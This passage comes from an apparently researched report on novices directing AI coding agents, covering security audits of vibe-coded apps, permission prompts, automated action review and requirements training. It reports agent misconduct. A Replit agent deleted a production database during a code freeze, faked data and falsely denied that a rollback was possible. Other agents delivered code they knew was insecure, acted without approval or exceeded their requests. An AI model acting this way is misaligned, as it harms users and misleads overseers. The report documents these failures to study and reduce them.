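Suppose the volunteer does say that only the shift coordinator should see phone numbers. The agent could still build a page that works like this:

1. A visitor's browser opens the page and asks the database for the list of volunteers.
2. The database sends complete records, including phone numbers, without checking who is asking.
3. Code in the page displays the names and hides the numbers.
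4. A curious visitor opens the browser's built-in inspection tools and reads the numbers.

To fix this, the agent has to add a check at step 2 so that the database sends the numbers only when the coordinator requests them. To test for the fault, the volunteer could ask the agent to request the records directly, without logging in, and show her everything that comes back. Opening the page without logging in would not reveal the fault, because the screen looks right.

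Many sites built with Lovable keep their data in Supabase, a database service that browsers can contact directly. Protecting that data depends on row-level security, a set of rules about which records each user may read or change. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the official record of a flaw in these rules on sites that Lovable generated up to mid-April 2025. Strangers could read or alter database tables without logging in. Lovable disputes the record, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, but a customer who has never heard of row-level security can hardly do so.

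### An audit of 200 applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for such flaws in applications already online. They searched public code on GitHub for traces of Claude Code or Lovable, such as a settings folder, and found 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials, poorly documented projects, and very small or very large ones, then kept only those where AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of all changes and lines of code. Of the 9,041 projects that remained, 984 were web applications with a working public address, and the researchers audited a random 200 of these.

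These traces show that AI wrote the code, but not who typed the requests or whether anyone read the result. People who publish documented projects on GitHub probably know more about software than the volunteer does.

Two AI systems audited every application, each using two sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged the many duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which reduced the candidates to 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed each remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. To check for missed flaws, two outside experts examined 20 applications without seeing the reports and found none.

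Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the average was about six. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical and 47% high in severity. The 15 smallest applications averaged about two flaws each, so even a simple sign-up page can be unsafe.

Broken access control, which includes the missing check described above, affected 64% of applications. Injection, where an attacker's text runs as code or as a database command, affected 54%, and faulty logins affected 52%. About three-quarters of the access-control flaws were in server code, which users never see. Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so their results don't show whether people would have done better.

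### From the flaw back to the request

Deng and colleagues also classified how each flaw arose.

| Origin of the flaw | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code lacked a necessary protection that the request apparently did not mention | 55.5% | A page displayed outside text without making it harmless first |
| The agent designed for a demonstration | 14.7% | The application kept access tokens in the browser, barely disguised |
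| The agent added a protection in some places only | 9.3% | A new check left 11 older functions open |
| A repair weakened a protection | 8.4% | The agent got around a login error by adding a login with a fixed password |
| The agent left a safety step to the user | 6.1% | The user published a database backup containing email addresses |
| The agent never finished a postponed task | 4.2% | The login never checked the password |
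| The agent relied on an invented technical detail | 1.1% | The code called an encryption function that does not exist |
| The instructions were insecure | 0.8% | A project file called for hiding a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

The researchers inferred the largest category from the code, its history and its comments, without access to the conversations, so it is weaker evidence that people leave out security requirements than it appears. If a builder had asked for a protection and the agent had failed to add it, the finished code would look the same as if the builder had never asked. Insecure instructions may also be more common than 0.8%, since the researchers could identify only those that survived in the project's files.

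Several of the other problems are hard to trace to the request. In the application that never checked passwords, anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that person. The agent had left itself a note to add the check later. A novice testing this login with her own correct password would conclude that it worked.

### Asking for security

Deng and colleagues replayed 70 of the flaws to find out how much wording matters. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw returned. The baseline setup used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each other setup changed one thing from the baseline, and they ran every setup three times per flaw.

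| Setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short request | 25.7% |
| Added: the result should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Added: a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Added: write well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Added: review your changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

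Any novice could ask for production-ready software, and doing so more than halved the rate. Adding technical detail raised it. The detailed instructions described how to build the feature but didn't mention the relevant security rule, and the researchers think the agents followed them more literally and relied less on their own judgment. This result gives the volunteer no reason to omit a plain statement of who may see phone numbers, because that statement is itself a security rule.

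In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A novice won't see a comment in the code, so she should at least read any warnings in the agent's messages and ask it to resolve them.

Asking an agent in general terms to write secure code helps less when the agent needs to know a particular organisation's rules. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described only what the software should do, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it resisted a known attack. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met both conditions in 25.1% of tasks. The benchmark favoured difficult cases where someone had already made a security mistake, so models would probably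 do better on ordinary software.

Success rates varied more by type of flaw than by model. On average, the models produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, which careful programmers routinely guard against. The rate was 18% for access control and 0.7% when the code had to withhold sensitive information. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the overall rate by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models that the researchers retested, but the rate for withholding sensitive information remained among the lowest.

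This seems to conflict with the replay experiment, in which the production-ready wording reduced the share of runs with flaws caused by unstated security rules from 24% to 6%. But those rules included standard practices, such as scrambling passwords before storing them, which the volunteer could request with a general phrase. An agent can't infer from standard practice whether a food bank's volunteers may see each other's phone numbers, so she has to state that rule herself.

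In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 applications twice, once with a fixed paragraph of security requirements and once without, for 400 in all. The paragraph asked for protections such as secure logins, checks on user input and access control. Automated scanners reported about 20 possible problems per application without the paragraph and 13 to 14 with it. Most of the reduction was in simple problems such as missing browser settings, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the reported problems.

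The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications used. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. The agents sometimes treated the requirements as features to build. Among 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the versions with the paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it. A novice who pastes in such a list may therefore get an unnecessary login system and packages she can't judge.

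In Andročec's earlier pilot, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), six applications had 51 confirmed problems without security requirements and 24 with them. Automated scans missed the most severe problem, which only manual testing found.

Security requirements may also make software less likely to work. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), an agent built web services with and without security requirements. In one of the two frameworks, attacks failed against 83% of the working services built with the requirements and 70% of those built without. Yet 15 services built with the requirements were both working and secure, compared with 16 built without, which implies that fewer of the services built with the requirements worked. The numbers are too small to establish this effect, but they give the volunteer a reason to test the ordinary functions again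 after asking for more security.

### Applications that run but do the wrong thing

Some failures stay hidden even though the user asked for the feature. For *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications through repeated requests to five tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit. The group recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns. It considers poor error handling and wrong business rules the most serious and common. The tests date from November 2025, and the analysis gives no rates, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

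In one example, a journal application had a button for summarising the day's entry. The agent had used a made-up key for the AI service instead of asking the user for a real one, so every request failed and the application displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". Someone who tried the button once, after a good day, could easily believe that it worked. Summarising two very different entries would expose the fault.

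Another example is a shop that should take 10% off orders over $40. The agent might instead take 10% off each item that costs more than $40. A customer who buys one item for $50 pays $45 under either rule. A customer who buys two items for $25 each should also pay $45, but the faulty version charges $50. An owner who tested only the first order would miss the error.

Unresponsive buttons are easier to find, because a user only has to click them. They are also common. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build applications from visual designs, 90.1% of the scored web applications had at least one control that did not respond to an automated test.

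In an overview of its research, Columbia DAPLab attributes part of the problem to agents treating a user's requirements as preferences, and argues that the surrounding system should enforce those requirements.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to leave it alone. Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the business software community SaaStr, had spent about 100 hours building a commercial application with Replit and posting about it online. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained on 17 July that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and reports.

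Lemkin then reported that the agent had deleted the production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data.

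Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on 20 July and said it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and improved its rollback system. It also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

Lemkin had stated the constraint, so a fuller specification would probably not have prevented the deletion. The agent failed to comply, and Replit had no technical barrier to stop it. Giving the agent a separate copy of the database protects the live records even if it ignores an instruction. Permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a particular action, are another possible barrier.

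The agent later called its action a catastrophic error and said it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent had just given false information about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. A novice can check an agent's claims about rollback by trying the platform's restore function herself, preferably before she needs it.

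A single incident like this can establish that a failure is possible, but not how often such failures happen. Here the company confirmed the central fact. In about nine in ten of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, the harm was wasted effort and lost trust, not irreversible damage, although the users there were developers. It is also unclear from news reports whether Lemkin's instruction was still in the text the model received when it deleted the data.

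Later summaries can introduce new errors. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, refers to permanent data loss, but Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data. Lemkin's background is also unclear from the coverage. Fortune's opening line calls him a software engineer, while TechTarget introduces him as a venture capital investor.

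### Exposed applications in 2026

The main incidents reported in 2026 involved data that strangers could read. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access searched for applications made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, often by employees without engineering or security training, and found 380,000 publicly accessible items. About 5,000 of these contained sensitive corporate data. One was a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Axios verified several other exposures, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

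Some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting, so these cases look like missing constraints, where nobody specified that the application should be private. Red Access's chief executive said his mother builds with Lovable and is unlikely to think about "role-based access", meaning different permissions for different users.

The companies objected that a public application is not in itself a security failure. Base44 said the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose, and both Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not supplied the addresses they needed to investigate. According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, Red Access replied that the apparent owners of a few dozen applications had confirmed the exposure when it contacted them.

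Scans of databases give somewhat stronger evidence than counts of public pages. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. The firm found 24,664 sites that sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and 7,403 of these included email addresses. Many of the records could be harmless, such as a public list of events, and some of the addresses could be contacts meant to be public. But the firm also found more than 200,000 chat messages, which few people would publish deliberately. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) describes a similar problem with Grok Build, where visitors could reach more than 35,000 applications without signing in.

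Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a clearer individual case. Its founder said that he had written none of the code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) recounts that the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's Supabase database. The database contained private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, and a stranger could have impersonated any agent on the site. This was probably another constraint missing from the specification, but the founder may have asked for private messages and received a site that only appeared to provide them. He may also have been able to write the code himself.

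Answering such questions would require the builders' prompts, which a scan of a finished site can't recover. A safer default would have protected many of the builders, whatever they typed. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, reports that since 30 October 2026 Supabase no longer makes new tables available through its data interface by default. Existing tables keep their current access, so if the food bank's volunteer records were in an exposed table before that date, the volunteer still has to ask who can read them.

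## Experiments on approving and limiting agent actions

A coding agent can stop before a risky action and ask the user for permission. This gives a novice a second chance to apply a constraint she never wrote down. The food bank volunteer may not have thought to say that the existing records must stay unchanged, but she might object if she saw that the agent was about to overwrite them. She will catch the problem only if she is still reading the permission prompts when this one appears and can recognise the problem from what it shows.

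Approval prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists five questions to ask before approving anything you did not write, though a novice probably could not answer them all: what the command touches, whether it names its target precisely, whether you can reverse it, whether it could reveal a password or key, and whether the agent could first get the same information without changing anything.

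Some violations never produce a useful approval prompt. For example, putting phone numbers on the sign-up page is an ordinary edit to one of the site's files, and the volunteer has to allow such edits to get a page at all.

### Approval, standing rules and automated review

Products control agents' actions in three main ways. With per-action approval, the user allows or denies each action as it comes up. A standing rule, such as never deleting files, allows or forbids a type of action in advance. With automated review, a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as too risky. These methods can overlap. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, which in effect creates a standing rule.

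In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted the user often or left decisions to a model that the user could barely control. The Claude chatbot sometimes left decisions to the model while appearing to ask the user. When set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking and later said it had inferred permission from the request. Users of such a product can't assume that nothing needed approval just because they saw no prompt.

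Automated review has since become more common. OpenAI had already added it to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A novice who starts using Claude Code today will therefore see few permission prompts unless she changes the setting.

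Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an early version decided which actions to allow. The agent could read files and edit project files without review. For most other actions, a reviewing model received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation could not influence its decision. The reviewing model checked each action against more than twenty rules about dangerous behaviour and against what the user had asked for. When an action was blocked, the agent looked for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code went back to asking the user for approval.

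In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Novices may be especially exposed to this error, because vague requests make it easier for a reviewer to infer consent that the user never gave.

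Automated review also does little to make up for a constraint missing from the specification. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the kinds of action the company wants to stop, such as sending private data to untrusted destinations or causing irreversible damage. Such a list can't include one food bank's rule about phone numbers. In the version of automated review that Anthropic described, the edit that breaks this rule would have skipped review altogether.

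### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its earlier article gave 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so neither figure proves that people are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by the company, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a prepared environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people read prompts less closely the more of them they see, would produce this decline, though some of it could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts.

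The testers had no data of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than the volunteer would be with her own records. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval. But even if the testers had caught far more of the dangerous commands, they would have approved many others.

Many users have largely stopped deciding whether to allow each agent action. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the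 approval prompt had given the user too little information.

### A trial of rules written in plain language

If prompts are hard to understand and tiring to answer, novices might do better to set rules beforehand in terms of consequences they recognise. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. The participants supervised an everyday assistant, not a coding agent, through a scripted day of emails, travel and errands that affected no real accounts.

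The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks participants had been given, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm a flight, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and announcing the trip publicly. Overreach here means only that nobody had requested the action, so it includes actions that some people might have welcomed, such as buying the insurance.

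One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For another 44, a model had selected in advance which actions could run without approval. Eight of the necessary actions ran automatically, and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 participants first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, choosing in each case whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

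| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. They also blocked about 15 points less than automated review, but this difference was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over the short session.

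Participants completed 94% of necessary actions when they approved each action and 97% with automated review. The rate also stayed high among participants who wrote rules. Their "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 necessary actions (about 3%), though these participants could also deny other necessary actions when prompted.

Not everyone was randomly assigned to a group, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. The gap was similar, at 25 points, among those who were randomly assigned.

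### When the rule was "ask me first"

Of their 140 rules, participants set 114 to "ask me first" and 16 to "never", and let the assistant go ahead in the other 10. An "ask me first" rule blocks nothing, though it sounds cautious. It leaves the decision until the assistant is already proposing the action and the person only has to agree.

The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran because participants had already chosen to let the assistant go ahead without asking, so about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that ran had a person's explicit approval. Participants also often departed from their earlier answers. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take such an action alone, then chose a rule that led to a prompt. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases.

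It is unclear why people who wrote rules approved more often. The most cautious of them had chosen "never" for some actions and so did not see prompts for those actions, which would raise the approval rate among those who did see them. But this can't explain the whole result, because the group also blocked less overreach in total, even counting the actions its "never" rules blocked. People who wrote rules may have felt that they had already taken precautions. Participants in all three groups, including the one with the weakest protection, reported a strong sense of control.

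Private information is the clearest case. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask", although both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate. Their choice was reasonable because they did not know what would come up that day. If the volunteer knows that a rule has no other exceptions, she can settle the matter in advance by writing "Never show phone numbers to anyone except the shift coordinator", provided that the agent or the database enforces it.

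No published trial seems to have compared these three arrangements with novices directing a coding agent. Yan's participants could understand every prompt because each described its action in plain words, such as "Read your private messages". A novice asked to approve a shell command would find it harder to tell what the command does.

### Prompts that show the original limit

An approval prompt can also mislead when the action looks harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

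Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of which broke the user's stated limits. Groups of 20 saw different versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the original limit and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
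| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but it also took more time and may have led to a few extra refusals of legitimate actions. It is unclear whether stating the combined effect helped, because the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, and their groups were small.

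The best version of the prompt repeated the user's words beside the request, but still let through about a quarter of the forbidden actions. It also depends on the user having stated a limit, because the prompt would have nothing to repeat if the volunteer had never mentioned phone numbers. A plain statement of the effect, such as "Anyone who opens this page will be able to read volunteers' phone numbers", might still remind the user of the rule, but the experiment did not include people who had not stated their limits.

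### How software practitioners decide

Two studies from late 2026 used self-reports to examine how people who use coding agents at work handle permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, analyzed survey responses from 203 developers after discarding nearly two-thirds of submissions as incomplete, careless or suspicious.

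Salerno and colleagues asked people about permissions, and just under half said they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after enough similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that approving something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

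The practitioners understood agents mainly by reading the changes, logs and finished output. They were less sure which data an agent had used or why it had asked for permission. Under deadline pressure, one practitioner generated code without reading it, tested it and shipped it when it worked.

Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The actions included running destructive commands and reading files with secret keys. Half of the developers also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much they used agents. This gives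 little reason to hope that warnings alone make people careful, though it doesn't show that knowing about incidents caused the lack of review.

Novices probably get approval fatigue too, since it comes from repetition, not expertise. It may set in sooner if they don't understand the prompts. Yan's 18-action day was too short to show this. Novices almost certainly also judge by what is visible, because the students building budgeting applications in Replit did. Novices who vibe code approve code they don't understand all the time, but for a different reason, which is that they can't rewrite it themselves, however long they take.

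Other habits may not carry over to novices. About three-quarters of the surveyed practitioners looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and two-thirds were less likely to allow something that did not fit the task. Both habits depend on knowing what a command does and what the task normally requires. The volunteer can't tell whether changing a server setting is part of building a sign-up page. Neither study included novices like her, so it remains untested whether they can spot a request that doesn't fit the task, or whether reading a list of changes makes them more careful, as it seemed to for developers.

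### What an agent may do and what the person asked for

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the person requested. Two of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described this. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The other found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's description. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they step in because an agent changed more than they had requested, compared with 34% who said they do so because it was about to run a risky command.

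The volunteer has to let the agent edit her site. If it also redesigns the home page, it stays within its permission but goes beyond her request. If it shows phone numbers on the sign-up page, it may stay within both the permission and the request, because she never ruled that out. Limiting the agent to one file could prevent the redesign, but a tighter permission could protect the phone numbers only if someone had already realised they needed protecting.

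People may also want the final say over actions they did ask for. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students who were new to delegating work to agents completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages. In one task, OpenClaw drafted an email to a professor and sent it from a test account. All 20 students objected that it sent the email without checking first. They rated how much they wanted the agent to ask on a five-point scale, averaging 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks, which included finding a file and planning a schedule.

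Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction with an agent that does more than the user would have authorised, even if it does the work well. The description doesn't quite fit the email, because the task was to send one, and one student acknowledged having told the agent to do so but still expected a chance to review it. The students also rated the email as the least successful result, so some of their discomfort may have been about the text. But they were far more relaxed about a high-stakes task in which the agent only identified the right file to submit and left the rest to them. They wanted to control the step that other people would see and that nobody could undo.

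Refusing permission can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee denied several requests, the agent stopped asking and switched to another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Denying a command doesn't necessarily rule out other ways of achieving the same purpose. If the volunteer denies a request to copy the volunteer table, she should add that the agent must not copy people's details in any other way.

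### More approvals or fewer, better questions

Yan's trial offers some support for asking users for approval more often. The people asked to approve every action blocked the most overreach. An approval request can also raise an issue the user had never considered. For example, a user who never wrote a rule about private messages can still object when an assistant proposes to read them. The Replit incident shows why a written constraint may need a technical barrier to enforce it.

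But the benefit depends on short sessions and plain prompts. If the volunteer has to approve everything a coding agent does, the one action that matters will look like the rest. She may also believe she is supervising the agent when she is only clicking through prompts.

Making actions reversible avoids this problem, because she doesn't have to catch each mistake beforehand. She can let the agent work on a trial copy of the site and restore an earlier version if necessary. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. A backup can restore deleted records, but it can't undo a leak of phone numbers that strangers have already read, and it doesn't help if she never notices the mistake.

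That leaves a few steps where a question is worth the interruption: publishing a page, sending a message, spending money, or changing live records. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. These figures suggest that users read plans and have opinions about them. They don't show that users catch more dangers by reviewing plans, since a rejection often just means the user wanted something different.

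For example, before the sign-up page goes live, the agent could tell the volunteer which details visitors will be able to see, warn her that she can't undo the disclosure, and ask whether the food bank wants that.

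## Trials of teaching and tools that improve specifications

An agent that asks about phone numbers only when the sign-up page is about to go live has already built the page around a guess. Researchers have also tried to help people earlier, for instance by teaching them to write fuller requests or by showing them how a model has understood a request. In six trials, they compared such help with an alternative. Five took a single session of 90 minutes or less, and in the sixth most people finished within a few days. None retested participants weeks later, so it's unknown how long any benefit lasts.

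### Teaching people to state requirements

In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson that requires no programming knowledge. The study involved 55 engineering students, most in their first year. About half took the lesson, which teaches a template for requesting a function: what the function takes as input, what it should output, how it turns one into the other, and an example with the correct result. These students also practised describing conditions and unusual cases, such as an empty list, and revising prompts that had failed. The other students spent the same time learning to trace what Python code does.

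Before and after the lesson, students attempted eight small problems like those in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, working only from examples. Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 after the code-tracing lesson. After adjustment for prior experience and confidence, the prompting group's advantage was about three-quarters of a problem, with a plausible range from just below zero to one and a half problems. The prompting lesson probably helped a little, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, because only the prompting group practised on the same kind of problem during the lesson.

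Students' confidence in working with language models rose much more than their scores. It increased by 35 points out of 100 after the prompting lesson, and by 22 points even among the students who had traced code, whose scores hardly improved.

The food bank volunteer could adapt the template to her page. She might write that the page takes a name and a choice of shift and adds the name to that shift's list. Her example might be that if eight people have already chosen Saturday morning, the ninth goes on the waiting list, and this would also serve as an acceptance criterion. However, the template has no part for constraints, so she could complete it without mentioning phone numbers or the existing volunteer records.

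A different kind of training had a larger effect. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 people with little or no background in language technology to two groups. One group received 40 minutes of training in stating requirements. The other watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial on prompting and then practised alone with ChatGPT, which is roughly the way many people learn now.

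During the training, participants tried out a version of Tetris and described its requirements, then did the same for an email proofreading assistant. A tutoring program compared what they wrote with a hidden list of requirements and responded to the most serious mistake or omission. If someone forgot the title above the board, the program might ask what was at the top. If someone wrote only that keys move the pieces, it might show them a game in which pieces could also move upwards, so they could see what their wording had allowed.

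In the test, participants had to reproduce a different game and a different chatbot by writing a prompt. Their score averaged the percentage of requirements they stated correctly and the percentage of features that worked when GPT-4o followed the prompt. The average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9% with requirements training. With the tutorial, it started at 24.8% and rose by only 0.7 percentage points. After requirements training, participants left out 3.2 requirements on average, down from 5.6, but stated slightly more requirements incorrectly.

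Participants could also revise one of their prompts after seeing what it produced. Eight of the 15 trained participants changed or added requirements, compared with two of the 15 in the tutorial group. Most of the others in the tutorial group only changed the wording or grammar, like the students in earlier experiments who got stuck rewording their prompts.

Ma and colleagues suspect that the reliable feedback made the difference, because people practising with ChatGPT found its responses too unpredictable to learn from. But the two groups' training differed in several ways, so the trial can't isolate the effect of feedback. The trained group also spent longer on the final test, 19 minutes compared with 14. Even after training, the highest score was 63%.

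The tutoring program could give this feedback only because someone had already written down the correct requirements, and no such list exists for the volunteer's page. Participants learned to notice and state requirements in a finished example, but that skill may not help the volunteer think of a rule that no example contains.

### Help with describing a need

People have far more information about their own work than a tutoring program does, but they may not realise which parts matter. In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software*, Stadler, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked 30 laypeople and 30 user experience (UX) experts to write a user scenario, a short account of a person's role, routine and difficulties that designers can use to work out what software should do. The laypeople wrote about their own jobs, and the UX experts wrote about someone else.

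About two-thirds of the participants could get brief suggestions from an AI assistant. A suggestion might be to describe the main bottlenecks in their work or the tools they used, but participants did the writing themselves. For some of them, the assistant's instructions included example scenarios. The remaining third had only basic functions, such as a preview of the formal requirements that a model would extract from their text.

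Two researchers then rated every scenario out of 100 for qualities such as clarity, realism and whether an outsider could understand it. Laypeople wrote five of the ten best scenarios and 14 of the best 25. People with the AI assistant made up two-thirds of the participants, so by chance they would have written about seven of the best ten and 17 of the best 25. They actually wrote eight and 21. They also wrote four of the nine worst scenarios, and the worst of all was by a UX expert who had the assistant.

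A chemist with access to the assistant explained that crystal structure files need different formatting in different programs, then asked for software to convert them. A car insurance adjuster without access to it asked for a "liability assessment module" but didn't describe any difficulty in his current work. An agent could build a module with that name, but the request gives little indication of what problem the module should solve.

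A similar assistant might ask the food bank volunteer how people sign up for shifts now. She might reply that the coordinator keeps everyone's phone number and makes all the calls, which would give the basis of her privacy rule before she had thought of it as a rule. Stadler and colleagues rated only the scenarios and the formal requirements extracted from them, so their study doesn't show whether such help leads to better software.

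### Restating code as editable steps

A model can misinterpret even a complete request. In 2023, Liu and colleagues built a spreadsheet system that lets users check for this without reading code. It translates the generated code into short steps in ordinary language, which users can edit and submit as a new request.

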